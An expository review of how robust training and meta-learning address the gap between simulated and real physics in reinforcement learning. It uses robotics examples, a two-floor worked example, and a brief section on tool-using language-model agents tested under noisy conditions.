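# Robust training and meta-learning as answers to the simulation-to-reality gap in reinforcement learning

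## The problem: a policy trained in simulation meets a machine it has not seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Learning this way takes an enormous number of attempts, and on a physical robot each attempt takes time, causes wear and risks breaking something. Researchers therefore tend to train in a physics simulator and copy the finished controller onto the robot. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robotic arm to push a puck to a target using about 100 million simulated time steps, which a 100-core cluster produced in roughly eight hours. At 25 decisions a second, one real arm would need more than six weeks of continuous pushing to produce as many.

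The simulator's physics is only approximately right, though. Roboticists call the mismatch between a simulator and the real system the reality gap. When Peng and colleagues trained a controller on a single setting of their simulator, it failed in all ten trials on the real arm.

Two families of methods address this gap. Robust training looks for one behaviour that works whatever the true physics is. Meta-learning trains a controller that infers the physics while it runs and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Whether the two can be combined in a principled way depends on what problem each one solves, and describing those problems requires defining a few terms.

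### Systems, policies and contexts

A control task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward rule. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the puck-pushing arm, a state is 52 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the gripper's position, and the puck's position and motion), and an action is seven target joint angles. The reward at each step is 0 if the puck is within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise.

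A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards given less weight. Because transitions can be random, training tries to increase the expected return. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that a single MDP always has an optimal policy that uses only the current state and the step number, so the policy doesn't need memory. Memory becomes useful when some relevant information is hidden from the policy.

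In simulation-to-reality transfer, the context is the set of physical parameters, such as mass or friction, that distinguish one simulated system from another. The engineer can read the context from the simulator during training, but the policy does not receive it on the real machine. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this setting as a contextual MDP, a collection of MDPs, one for each context, in which the context stays the same for a whole episode. In the survey, "zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training on the system it ends up controlling. A simulator set contains all the systems that a simulator can produce by varying the context.

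Domain randomization makes use of the simulator set. The engineer chooses a probability distribution $p$ over contexts, the simulator draws a new context at the start of each episode, and training maximises the return averaged over the draws. If $J(\pi, c)$ stands for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the system with context $c$, the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, c)\,].$$

Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each link in the arm ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value, joint damping ranged from a fifth of its default to twenty times, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. A memoryless policy (one that chooses its action from the current state alone) succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials after randomized training, and in none of 10 without it. There were few trials, but chance is unlikely to explain so large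 a difference.

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace it to 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and so achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a robot. Muratore and colleagues also note that drawing parameters once per episode is the most common practice but has no rigorous theoretical justification. There are practical reasons for it, however. For example, if the program redraws the sizes of stacked cubes at every step, the cubes lose contact or overlap, and the stack moves for reasons unrelated to physics.

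*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) treats the distribution $p$ as a prior over the parameter values that are plausible before any real data come in. In practice, however, the ranges are often much wider than engineers' actual uncertainty. For example, a range might include a link mass four times what the manufacturer of a commercial robot arm states, though presumably nobody suspects the link weighs that much. Engineers choose such ranges because they seem to help, so the average return over them does not predict the return on the real machine.

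### Where the reality gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) groups the sources of the gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design, and argues that the gap consists of many small gaps with separate causes.

Simulators simplify the dynamics, meaning how the system moves. They usually treat links and objects as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They reduce contact to a few points with simplified friction, while real surfaces deform, stick and slip. Few simulators model the battery, even though the motors can deliver less torque when its voltage sags. Even where the equations are right, they need friction coefficients and inertias, some of which are hard to measure and change with wear. Friction is a common source of error. Muratore and colleagues describe simulators that underestimate it, so the motor commands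 are too weak to get the real robot moving.

Sensing errors arise because real cameras have lens flare, real depth sensors leave missing patches, and many simulators model sensor noise as Gaussian with a fixed variance. Actuation errors arise because a simulated motor typically delivers the commanded torque at once, whereas a real one lags and has dead zones and play in its gears. Delays occur in several places, from the power electronics to the communication link between computer and robot. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) instead groups the differences between simulation and reality by the part of the MDP they affect (observation, action, transition or reward). It therefore also covers reward functions that the designer got wrong because the simulator left out some real situation.

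Training makes a simulator's errors more harmful than ordinary modelling errors, because the optimiser favours any behaviour that raises the simulated return, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the simulated physics. The resulting policy may rely on the effects that the simulator gets wrong.

How much each source matters varies with the task. Peng and colleagues trained a policy with memory that succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm, then repeated the training, each time leaving one group of parameters unrandomized. Success fell to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed interval between actions (their stand-in for delay), and 25% without sensor noise. Timing and sensing therefore mattered more than mass on this arm, though each figure comes from 12 to 28 trials of one task.

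The debate between robust training and meta-learning is mostly about dynamics. A weak motor or a delayed command is partly a dynamics problem, because it changes which state comes next. The rendering of camera images does not affect the dynamics, and a separate literature covers it.

### Measuring the damage

Two quantities go by the name "sim-to-real gap", and they can disagree badly. The one that suits the question here is transfer loss: the return of the best policy for the real system minus the return of the transferred policy there. With $c^*$ for the real system,

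$$\text{transfer loss}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c^*) - J(\pi, c^*).$$

Chen and colleagues use this definition, and so does *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. Da and colleagues instead subtract a policy's real performance from its simulated performance. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of that difference, call it the performance gap, and describe the whole field's aim as reducing it.

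Closing the performance gap is a poor aim if taken literally. A robot that stands still scores the same in the simulator and the laboratory, so it has no performance gap, but its transfer loss is about as large as it can be for a robot that does no harm. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same warning about the difference between training and test scores, because a policy that acts at random is likely to reduce that difference to zero.

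Hardly anyone can measure transfer loss, because the formula contains the return of the best possible policy on the real machine, and engineers who had that policy would not need the simulator. Experimenters therefore report returns or success rates on the real machine. These are enough to compare policies on one machine, since the unknown term is the same for all of them, but not to compare results across machines. A low return on a slippery floor may mean that the policy is poor or that even the best policy would do badly there, and only the transfer loss separates the two.

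### In range and out of range

Chen and colleagues assume that the real system is a member of the simulator set, but the engineer doesn't know which one. The engineer therefore has the right kind of model and lacks only its parameter values. This is the in-range case, where the real system lies inside the set of contexts used in training.

The assumption that the real machine matches some setting of the simulator often fails. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, separates parametric mismatches, where the simulator has the wrong value for something like mass or friction, from non-parametric ones, where it leaves out an effect such as complex aerodynamics, fluid dynamics or tyre dynamics (Shi, *Sim2Real Robot Learning*). A simulator that doesn't model air may have no setting that matches a drone in gusty wind. A real system can also have lower friction than any value the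 engineer included. Widening the range of values fixes that mismatch, but it doesn't help with an effect that no parameter controls.

Some test conditions are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the training range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 at a gravity strength of 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 at a friction of 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a way the policy never saw in training, while a test at friction 0.2 is clearly outside the range. Training commonly draws the parameters independently, which in principle allows every combination of values within their ranges. But 95 parameters, each set only to "high" or "low", give about $4 \times 10^{28}$ combinations, and the training described by Peng and colleagues amounted to about a million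 episodes. A test whose values are all in range may therefore still be far from any combination the policy trained on.

A policy can also succeed on a system outside its training range. Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps under the puck. The packet lowered the friction, very possibly to a value still within the training range, but its shifting contents also changed the contact in ways that no simulator parameter described. The arm succeeded in 91% of trials, about the same as without the packet. A policy probably transfers if the new system behaves enough like one from training in the ways that matter for the task.

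The distinction matters because it affects how useful observations of the real machine are. If the machine's context is within the training range, a few seconds of motion can narrow it down, and the policy can act on the estimate. Outside that range, no estimate will be correct, and the nearest match may lead to the wrong behaviour. Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) build on this split in *GRAM*, a method for controlling a four-legged robot. They aim for adaptation in contexts like those of training and worst-case protection elsewhere, and they describe these as two types of generalisation with different objectives. When a policy does well in the worst case over some set of systems, the guarantee covers only that set, and a real machine outside it benefits only if the disturbances used in training happen to resemble the machine's behaviour.

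### Two choices

Domain randomization trains a policy to maximise its average return over the contexts in a simulator set. Robust training algorithms instead maximise the return on the worst context, $\min_c J(\pi, c)$, or a compromise such as the average return over the worst tenth of cases.

The designer also has to decide what information the policy can use. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. A history-dependent policy also uses past states, actions and rewards, so it can infer the context. It is typically implemented with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. Meta-learning needs a history-dependent policy or some other way to adapt.

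The training objective and the policy's memory can be chosen independently, which gives four combinations, but the common labels blur the two choices. Shi describes domain randomization as a single policy that works for many parameter values, "essentially, robust control", and learning to adapt as adaptive control, adding that one can do both. This is a fair description of how engineers think about the methods. However, domain randomization optimises an average, so the policy may still fail badly in a rare context, and Peng and colleagues ran it both with and without memory. In this literature "robust" often means only "trained on many systems", whereas in the strict sense it refers to the training objective, whether or not the policy has memory.

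### A robot on two floors

A small example shows all four combinations. A robot has to walk 10 steps on a floor that is grippy with probability 0.9 and slippery with probability 0.1. The floor stays the same for the whole episode, and the robot's state does not include it. At each step the robot chooses a fast or a slow gait. The fast gait earns a reward of 10 on the grippy floor and −20 on the slippery one, while the slow gait earns 5 on the grippy floor and 4 on the slippery one. The rewards are deterministic, so a policy that remembers its rewards can identify the floor after one step in either gait.

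When the floor is known in advance, the best policy is to walk fast on the grippy floor, for a return of 100, and slowly on the slippery floor, for a return of 40. A policy's transfer loss on each floor is how far its return falls below the best return for that floor.

| Policy | Return, grippy | Return, slippery | Mean return | Transfer loss, grippy | Transfer loss, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
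| Always fast | 100 | −200 | 70 | 0 | 240 |
| Always slow | 50 | 40 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Fast first, then adapt | 100 | 16 | 91.6 | 0 | 24 |
| Slow first, then adapt | 95 | 40 | 89.5 | 5 | 0 |

In the adaptive rows, a robot that starts fast on the slippery floor gets −20 on the first step and 4 on each of the remaining nine, for a total of 16. A robot that starts slowly on the grippy floor gets 5 on the first step and 10 on each of the remaining nine, for a total of 95. The means weight the two floors by 0.9 and 0.1.

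Without memory, maximising the mean return selects always fast, which averages 70 against 49 for always slow but returns −200 on one floor in ten. Maximising the worst-case return selects always slow, which raises the worst return from −200 to 40 but lowers the mean by 21 points. With memory, the two objectives select policies that differ only in their first step. Fast first has the best mean, while slow first has the better worst case, 40 against 16. Choosing slow first lowers the mean by only 2.1 points, compared with 21 points without memory.

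That result depends on the slow gait being informative. If the slow gait earned 4 on both floors, a slow first step would reveal nothing, and any fast step would risk the penalty. The best worst-case policy would then walk slowly throughout and earn 40 on either floor, while the policy that tries the fast gait first would still average 91.6. The average return lost to caution would rise from 2.1 points to 51.6, because optimizing for the worst case rules out risking the penalty on the worst floor to identify which floor it is.

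Much also depends on the probabilities, which the engineer chooses in a simulator. If the slippery floor had a probability above 5/29 (about 17%), slow first would do better than fast first on average too, and always slow would do better than always fast. An engineer who over-represents hard conditions in domain randomization can therefore get the cautious policy without writing a worst-case objective.

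How we measure "worst" also matters. The always-slow and slow-first policies have the same worst-case return, 40, although slow-first earns nearly twice as much on the grippy floor. Their worst-case transfer losses are 50 for always-slow and 5 for slow-first. The slippery floor is hard for every policy, so each policy's minimum return comes from that floor and doesn't reflect how much return the policy loses on the grippy one.

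So far, the real floor has been one of the two in the simulator. But a real floor could also be grippy for the first step and slippery for the other nine, which the simulator cannot produce because it fixes the floor for the episode. Both adaptive policies would classify this floor as grippy after one step. If they then used the fast gait for the remaining steps, fast first would end on −170 and slow first on −175. They might react to the first slip, but the training objective doesn't make them do so, because training never included a floor that changed. Even if both switched to the slow gait straight after that slip, they would end on 22 and 17, less than the 41 earned by always slow, the policy with the lowest mean in the table.

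## The case for robust training: one behaviour that holds up across all plausible physics

A robot can learn how its body responds only by moving, and its first few movements may break it. If a legged robot's motors are weaker than the simulated ones, it may fall before any controller can detect the difference. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a transferred policy can endanger people nearby as well as the robot. People who favour robust training therefore care most about how well a policy performs on the real robot before it has learned anything there. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) call this direct-transfer performance in *EPOpt*.

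Advocates of robust training also distrust average performance as a measure of how good a policy is. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the example of a self-driving car. Passengers and regulators are unlikely to be reassured that the car typically avoids crashes. They would rather know that its designers made it act conservatively even in unlikely situations, though this makes it somewhat slower.

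The strict form of robust training also requires less knowledge from the engineer, who must specify which physics are possible but not how probable each one is. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui object to the Bayesian alternative because it requires a complete prior distribution over the transition probabilities, which is hard to supply in practice.

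### Robust Markov decision processes

The theory behind this position predates deep reinforcement learning and had little to do with robots. It addressed statistical error. If an analyst estimates transition probabilities from historical records and computes the optimal policy as if the estimates were exact, small errors in them can make the policy perform much worse than expected. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui proposed similar remedies at about the same time.

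A robust MDP replaces the single transition rule of an ordinary MDP with a collection of them. For each state $s$ and action $a$ there is an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, which contains every probability distribution over next states that the analyst considers possible. The value of a policy is its expected return under the least favourable choice from these sets, and the goal is the policy with the highest such value:

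$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Theorists describe the minimum as the move of an opponent, usually called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the physics under which it performs worst.

Ordinary MDPs are tractable because of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. An algorithm can start with a rough guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. The robust version inserts a minimum:

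$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

Suppose a robot can stride or shuffle across a gap. If it strides, the probability that it stays upright is between 0.8 and 0.95, with a best estimate of 0.9. Crossing upright is worth 10 and falling is worth 0. Shuffling always works but is slower, so it is worth 8.5. Under the ordinary equation, which uses the best estimate, striding is worth 9, so the robot strides. Under the robust equation, which uses 0.8, the lowest probability in the range, striding is worth only 8, so the robot shuffles.

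The extra minimisation takes little computation if the sets have a convenient shape. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, Iyengar's robust algorithm needed about as many rounds as the ordinary one (a little over 150) and roughly twice the computing time.

This objective gives less protection than the opening argument requires. As Rigter points out, it accounts for uncertainty about the physics but not for random variation between runs, because it takes an expectation within each candidate system. A policy with the best worst-case expected return could still fail in one run out of twenty. That may be acceptable for a process that repeats thousands of times, but less so for the first run of an expensive robot. The objective also protects the hardware only to the extent that the reward penalises damage.

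### Why the classical theory has nothing to learn

The robust Bellman equation depends on rectangularity, the assumption that nature's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choices anywhere else, or at the same state later on. Without this independence, the minimum over a whole episode would not split into a separate minimum for each step, and the recursion would fail.

Iyengar shows how odd this can be with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and then reveals its exact colour. There is only one urn, so the same unknown proportion governs both announcements, but rectangularity allows a different proportion for each. If all 60 balls are blue for the first announcement, the ball is certainly not green. If all 60 are then green for the second, a ball that is not green must be red.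 The probability of red comes out as 1, although exactly a third of the balls are known to be red.

The same thing happens to a machine with fixed but unknown physics. Its motor, for example, may be wired forwards or backwards. At each of 10 steps the controller sends one of two commands, and earns 1 if the machine moves towards its target and −1 if it moves away. With fixed wiring, a policy that tries one command and switches if it was wrong earns at least 8. Under rectangularity, the wiring can change after each command is sent so that the machine moves away, which gives every policy a worst case of −10, whether or not it adapts to what happens.

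Iyengar proves that in a rectangular problem, a policy can perform optimally using only the current state (and the step number, if the episode has a fixed length). Memory doesn't help because past transitions give no information about what nature will do next, so there is no context to infer. The classical theory therefore doesn't show that caution is better than adaptation, since its assumptions leave nothing to adapt to.

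Both papers recognise the difficulty. Iyengar distinguishes a dynamic model, in which the physics can change at every visit to a state, from a static one, in which it stays fixed. He proves that any policy that applies one fixed rule from state to action has the same worst-case value in both models. He also remarks, without proof, that such policies are not optimal in the static model. Nilim and El Ghaoui call the static model statistically attractive but apparently hard to solve. They build their uncertainty sets on the assumption that the physics is fixed, then solve the version with changing physics as a pessimistic approximation. They prove that the difference between the two versions vanishes for long discounted problems, but their proof covers only policies that choose actions from the state and the time alone. The motor example shows how much a policy with memory can gain.

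The rectangularity assumption fits better when the unknown quantity changes quickly. In Iyengar's routing example, a driver returns to the same junction hours later, when the traffic may well have changed, but a data packet returns so soon that the delays are probably the same. The assumption is therefore reasonable for gusts of wind on a drone but poor for the drone's mass.

### Training against a learned adversary

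The classical algorithms go through every state, so they do not scale to robots whose states are lists of continuous joint angles and speeds. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaced nature with a second neural network. Its method, RARL, rests on the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected has the same effect as an extra force on the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that copes with any such force should cope with many simulator errors without anyone having to list them in advance.

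RARL trains two policies in one simulator. The protagonist controls the robot, and the adversary applies forces at points the engineer has chosen. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Both policies start with random parameters and observe the current state at every step. The algorithm holds the adversary fixed while it improves the protagonist for some number of iterations on simulated episodes. It then holds the protagonist fixed while it improves the adversary in the same way, and repeats the cycle. The alternation matters because a protagonist that faced a fixed adversary could simply learn that adversary's pattern of forces. The main setting is the maximum force the adversary can apply. At zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training, and if the force is large enough, no protagonist can do the task.

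Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five standard simulated bodies, with 50 training runs from different random starting points for each. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. On the walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a plane, the adversary pushed on both feet. With no disturbance at test time, the best RARL policy scored 5,854 on the walker against 5,418 for the baseline, and 5,444 against 5,093 on a running body called the half-cheetah. It scored about 1% less than the baseline on a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, and the two tied on a balancing pole. When the researchers changed the mass of the torso or the friction of the floor after training, the RARL policies kept more of their return than the baseline did. On the hopper, the learned adversary pushed up against gravity while the foot was on the ground. This reduces friction, so the effect was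 similar to that of a slippery floor, which supports the idea behind the method.

The baseline was trained without any pushes, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of an adversary from the benefit of disturbances in general, including random ones. All the tests also took place in simulation, where the experimenters chose the mismatches themselves.

RARL keeps the central feature of rectangularity, because the adversary picks a new force at every step and its earlier choices don't limit it. Nothing about the adversary except its policy stays constant during an episode, so the protagonist has little reason to infer hidden physics. Pinto and colleagues also gave the protagonist no memory for doing so.

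Later work kept the adversarial game but tried to improve the training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and updates only the few that currently hurt the protagonist most. The resulting protagonist handled disturbances better than one trained with an earlier method that averages over all the adversaries in a group. When the experimenters updated every adversary, they were surprised that the protagonist did poorly even against the most harmful member of its own training group. Training against a single RARL adversary still gave reasonable protection against simple noise in the actions.

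*Taming the Adversary* (2026) identifies a different weakness in RARL. The adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, and the disturbances then become too aggressive and destabilise training. Its remedy, borrowed from classical robust control, is to make the objective the ratio of the protagonist's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. The adversary then gains nothing from a large push that does only proportionate damage, and there is no separate penalty on force to tune. Stable training seems to have remained a basic difficulty for RARL for nine years, since a 2026 paper still had to address it.

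### Training on the worst tenth of simulators

Rajeswaran and colleagues took a different route, which stays closer to domain randomization. It randomizes the simulator in the same way but learns only from the draws where the policy does badly. The strict worst case would make training depend on a single extreme draw, so EPOpt uses the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a fraction $\epsilon$ it maximises

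$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[\,J(\pi,c)\ \big|\ J(\pi,c) \le q_{\epsilon}(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is again the expected return in context $c$, and $q_{\epsilon}(\pi)$ is the level that this return stays at or below in a fraction $\epsilon$ of contexts. At $\epsilon = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

In one iteration of the experiments, the algorithm drew 240 sets of physical parameters and ran the current policy once on each, for up to 1,000 steps. It then improved the policy using only the 10% of runs with the lowest returns (24 runs). Early in training, when nearly every run was bad, this selection made learning unstable because the algorithm mostly learned what to avoid and had few good runs to imitate. The first iterations therefore used all the runs.

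EPOpt selects the worst tenth of runs rather than the worst tenth of systems. A run can land in that tenth because the torso was heavy or because it started from an awkward position, and with one run per system there is no way to separate the two causes. This departs from the formula but has a useful side effect, since EPOpt also trains against bad luck within a run, which robust MDPs don't protect against.

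In the clearest experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained three ordinary policies for the simulated hopper, with the torso mass set to 3, 6 and 9 respectively, and one EPOpt policy on masses drawn from a bell curve centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. They then tested all four across the range from 3 to 9. Under each ordinary policy, the hopper fell over at masses only slightly different from the one used in training. The EPOpt policy kept it hopping at nearly all masses, with almost no loss of performance. Another test varied friction, damping and inertia in training but fixed the mass at 6. The resulting policy still handled a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too.

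CVaR training reduces the number of bad outcomes but does not eliminate them. In a test over a grid of physical parameters with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the mean return was 2,889 and only 10% of results fell below 2,633, but the worst 5% were at or below 1,662. Every test was run in simulation, as with RARL.

Unlike the classical theory, EPOpt keeps each simulated system's parameters fixed for the whole run. This matters for any combination with meta-learning because it gives the policy a fixed context to infer. The hopper's policy had no memory with which to infer it, but the objective allows policies that do.

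Many engineers settled for plain domain randomization, which is EPOpt with $\epsilon = 1$. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard response in robotics. It is simpler and learns from every simulated run, whereas EPOpt with $\epsilon = 0.1$ discards nine in ten.

### What robustness costs in data

Theorists have found that learning a guarantee over many systems does not always take more data than learning to perform well on one. According to the abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Taming the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning*, robust MDPs are not necessarily harder or easier to learn than ordinary MDPs. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the size and shape of the uncertainty set, sometimes in surprising ways.

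Robust training can need fewer or more samples than standard training, depending on the shape of the uncertainty set. Some sets allow a fixed share of probability to move to the worst state at every step. The distant future is then similarly poor under every policy, so errors in estimating it matter less and fewer samples are enough. A set with another shape may allow the probability of rare events to increase many times over. The value of a policy then depends on events that the samples hardly ever contain, so learning takes more samples.

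When a robot trains in a simulator, where samples are easy to generate, this affects how much computation training needs more than whether training is feasible. It matters more when the data come from real machines. It also gives engineers a reason to choose the shape of an uncertainty set deliberately.

### The same idea in tool-using agents

Randomized training has recently spread from robots to language models that call external software, such as a search service or a database. Developers usually test these models under clean conditions, but in real use people mistype requests, two tools share a name, and servers time out. Zhou and colleagues treat this difference as a reality gap. They built a benchmark of 3,522 disturbed tasks by applying 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure, to 199 clean tasks.

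Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Runtime errors such as timeouts lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 37.7 points in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compared with 29.3 points in the 8-billion-parameter version.

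Zhou and colleagues then retrained a 3-billion-parameter model on disturbed examples instead of clean ones, using the same learning algorithm. The examples covered 16 of the 22 disturbances and left out all six runtime errors. Accuracy on disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same (64.3% against 63.8%). The loss from runtime errors also shrank, from 31.5 points to 23.1, despite their absence from training. The main change was in failures where the model made no second attempt, which fell from 380 to about 240. Failures where it made a wrong attempt rose from 428 to about 462.

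This resembles the hopper that coped with unfamiliar masses. Training on some kinds of variation partly protects against others, but also training on the kind the agent will face protects it more. In a further test, Zhou and colleagues trained only on mistyped requests and duplicate tools, and accuracy on misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they added misleading descriptions to the training set, accuracy reached 30.3%.

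The result supports broad training more than worst-case training, because the disturbances were drawn uniformly and the objective was an average. The agent also sees the error message before its second attempt, so its persistence is a reaction to the error and already a little like adaptation. The result comes from a single small model trained on short tasks.

### The charge of over-caution

The main objection to robust training, as Rigter states it, is that it can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. For example, a robot that shuffles everywhere because one floor in a thousand might be icy is safe but not very useful.

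The size of this performance loss varies across studies. In Iyengar's numerical tests, policies built for 95% confidence lost about 15% of their value when the estimated probabilities were correct, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of ordinary policies. Pinto and colleagues found a loss of about 1% on two bodies and a gain on two others. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw almost no loss on the hopper. Queeney and colleagues, whose GRAM method partly responds to this objection, measured the loss on a simulated four-legged robot.

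These results are compatible, because how much performance a policy loses by being robust depends on whether one behaviour suits all the systems in the set. A hopper can apparently use much the same gait at any mass from 3 to 9, so it loses little. When the best behaviours conflict, as with the fast and slow gaits on the two floors, a policy that can't tell the systems apart must do worse than the best possible on at least one of them. The favourable results for RARL and EPOpt may therefore be due as much to the use of hoppers and walkers as to the methods.

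One way to reduce over-caution is to use smaller uncertainty sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that much over-caution comes from crude sets, such as a separate interval for each transition probability, which represent statistical uncertainty poorly. A better set contains only the distributions that fit the data. For example, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses a history of observations to derive a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

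In Iyengar's version, the set contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the estimate (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most a threshold. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of observations. With three possible next states and 95% confidence, it is about 0.03 after 100 observations of a given state and action, so the probability of any outcome can differ from the estimate by at most about 0.12. After 10,000 observations this limit falls to about 0.012, so robust training becomes less cautious as data accumulates.

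The case for robust training began with a machine that has produced no data, and EPOpt uses a robust policy to collect the first data safely. It trains the policy on a broad distribution of parameters, runs it on the target system, uses Bayes' rule to concentrate the distribution on parameters that explain what happened, and trains again. In a simulated test where the target lay far from the centre of the initial distribution, five runs on the target were enough for a policy that hopped without falling, and eleven for a good one. Training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 runs.

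Rectangularity limits how much smaller sets can help. Unknown friction is a single number, but a rectangular set built from its range also includes physics in which the floor is slippery whenever the robot leans left and grippy whenever it leans right. Robust training optimises against that pattern if it is the most damaging one. Narrowing the friction range shrinks the set but doesn't remove such combinations. Methods such as EPOpt avoid them by sampling whole simulators, each with one friction value. Any set small enough to allow bold behaviour is also more likely to exclude the real robot's physics.

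The other reply is to soften the criterion. CVaR does this through $\epsilon$, and Rajeswaran and colleagues report that smaller values reduce the variation in return but slightly lower the average. RARL does something similar by limiting the adversary's force. Rigter also considers minimax regret, which amounts to minimising the worst-case transfer loss instead of maximising the worst-case return.

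CVaR gives up one of the original attractions of robust training because it needs probabilities. Which cases count as "the worst tenth" depends on the engineer's chosen distribution over contexts. CVaR may also reduce caution less than its name suggests. For a memoryless robot on the two floors, where only one floor in ten is slippery, CVaR selects the slow gait unless it averages over more than the worst 58% of cases. Above that threshold, the robot walks fast on both floors, including the slippery one.

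## The case for meta-learning: a policy that works out the machine while it runs

Advocates of meta-learning think that much over-caution arises because the policy, like the memoryless robot on the two floors, can't tell one machine from another. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) makes this argument about quadrotors, drones with four propellers. Suppose a quadrotor reaches a state where an agile one could continue its task but a sluggish one would crash unless it recovered at once. A memoryless policy trained on both has to recover every time, even on an agile quadrotor.

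A machine's responses to commands usually reveal its physics quickly. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded movement in a way that depends on load, friction and motor strength. On a drone, if a motor command of 1 produces an acceleration of 1 and a command of 2 produces 4, thrust must rise with the square of the command. If every effect arrives one step late, the motors have a delay.

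The policy doesn't need to identify every parameter. A drone with twice the thrust and twice the weight climbs just as fast, so only the ratio of thrust to weight matters for climbing. This makes the inference easier than measuring the machine in full, which would require telling apart combinations of parameters that produce the same motion.

### What meta-learning optimises

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy. Meta-RL produces a procedure that turns experience of one machine into a policy for that machine. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts to a single machine over a "lifetime" of $H$ episodes, during which the context stays the same. The outer loop runs many lifetimes on different simulated machines and improves the inner loop. With $f_\theta$ for the adaptation procedure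 and $G_h$ for the return of episode $h$, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=K+1}^{H} G_h \ \Big|\ f_\theta,\, c\Big]\Big].$$

$K$ is the number of episodes at the start of a lifetime that don't count. If $K = 0$, the policy has to perform well from the first step. If $K$ is larger, it can explore first, and Beck and colleagues note that this encourages it to take more risks. In the two-floor example with $K = 1$, the robot could try the fast gait in the first episode, find out which floor it was on, and then earn the full 100 or 40 in the next. The formula would ignore a slip in the first episode, but a real robot might still break a leg, so the choice of $K$ affects safety as well as learning speed.

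Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks. Meta-training takes much more data than ordinary training, and the resulting procedure is fitted to the machines it trained on, so it may work less well on others. A simulator makes it practical to collect the extra data. The main objection to meta-learning is based on the second drawback.

Methods differ mainly in where they store what they learn about the machine. Some change the policy's weights (the numbers inside its neural network), some keep the information in the network's memory, and others compute an explicit estimate of the context.

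### Changing the weights

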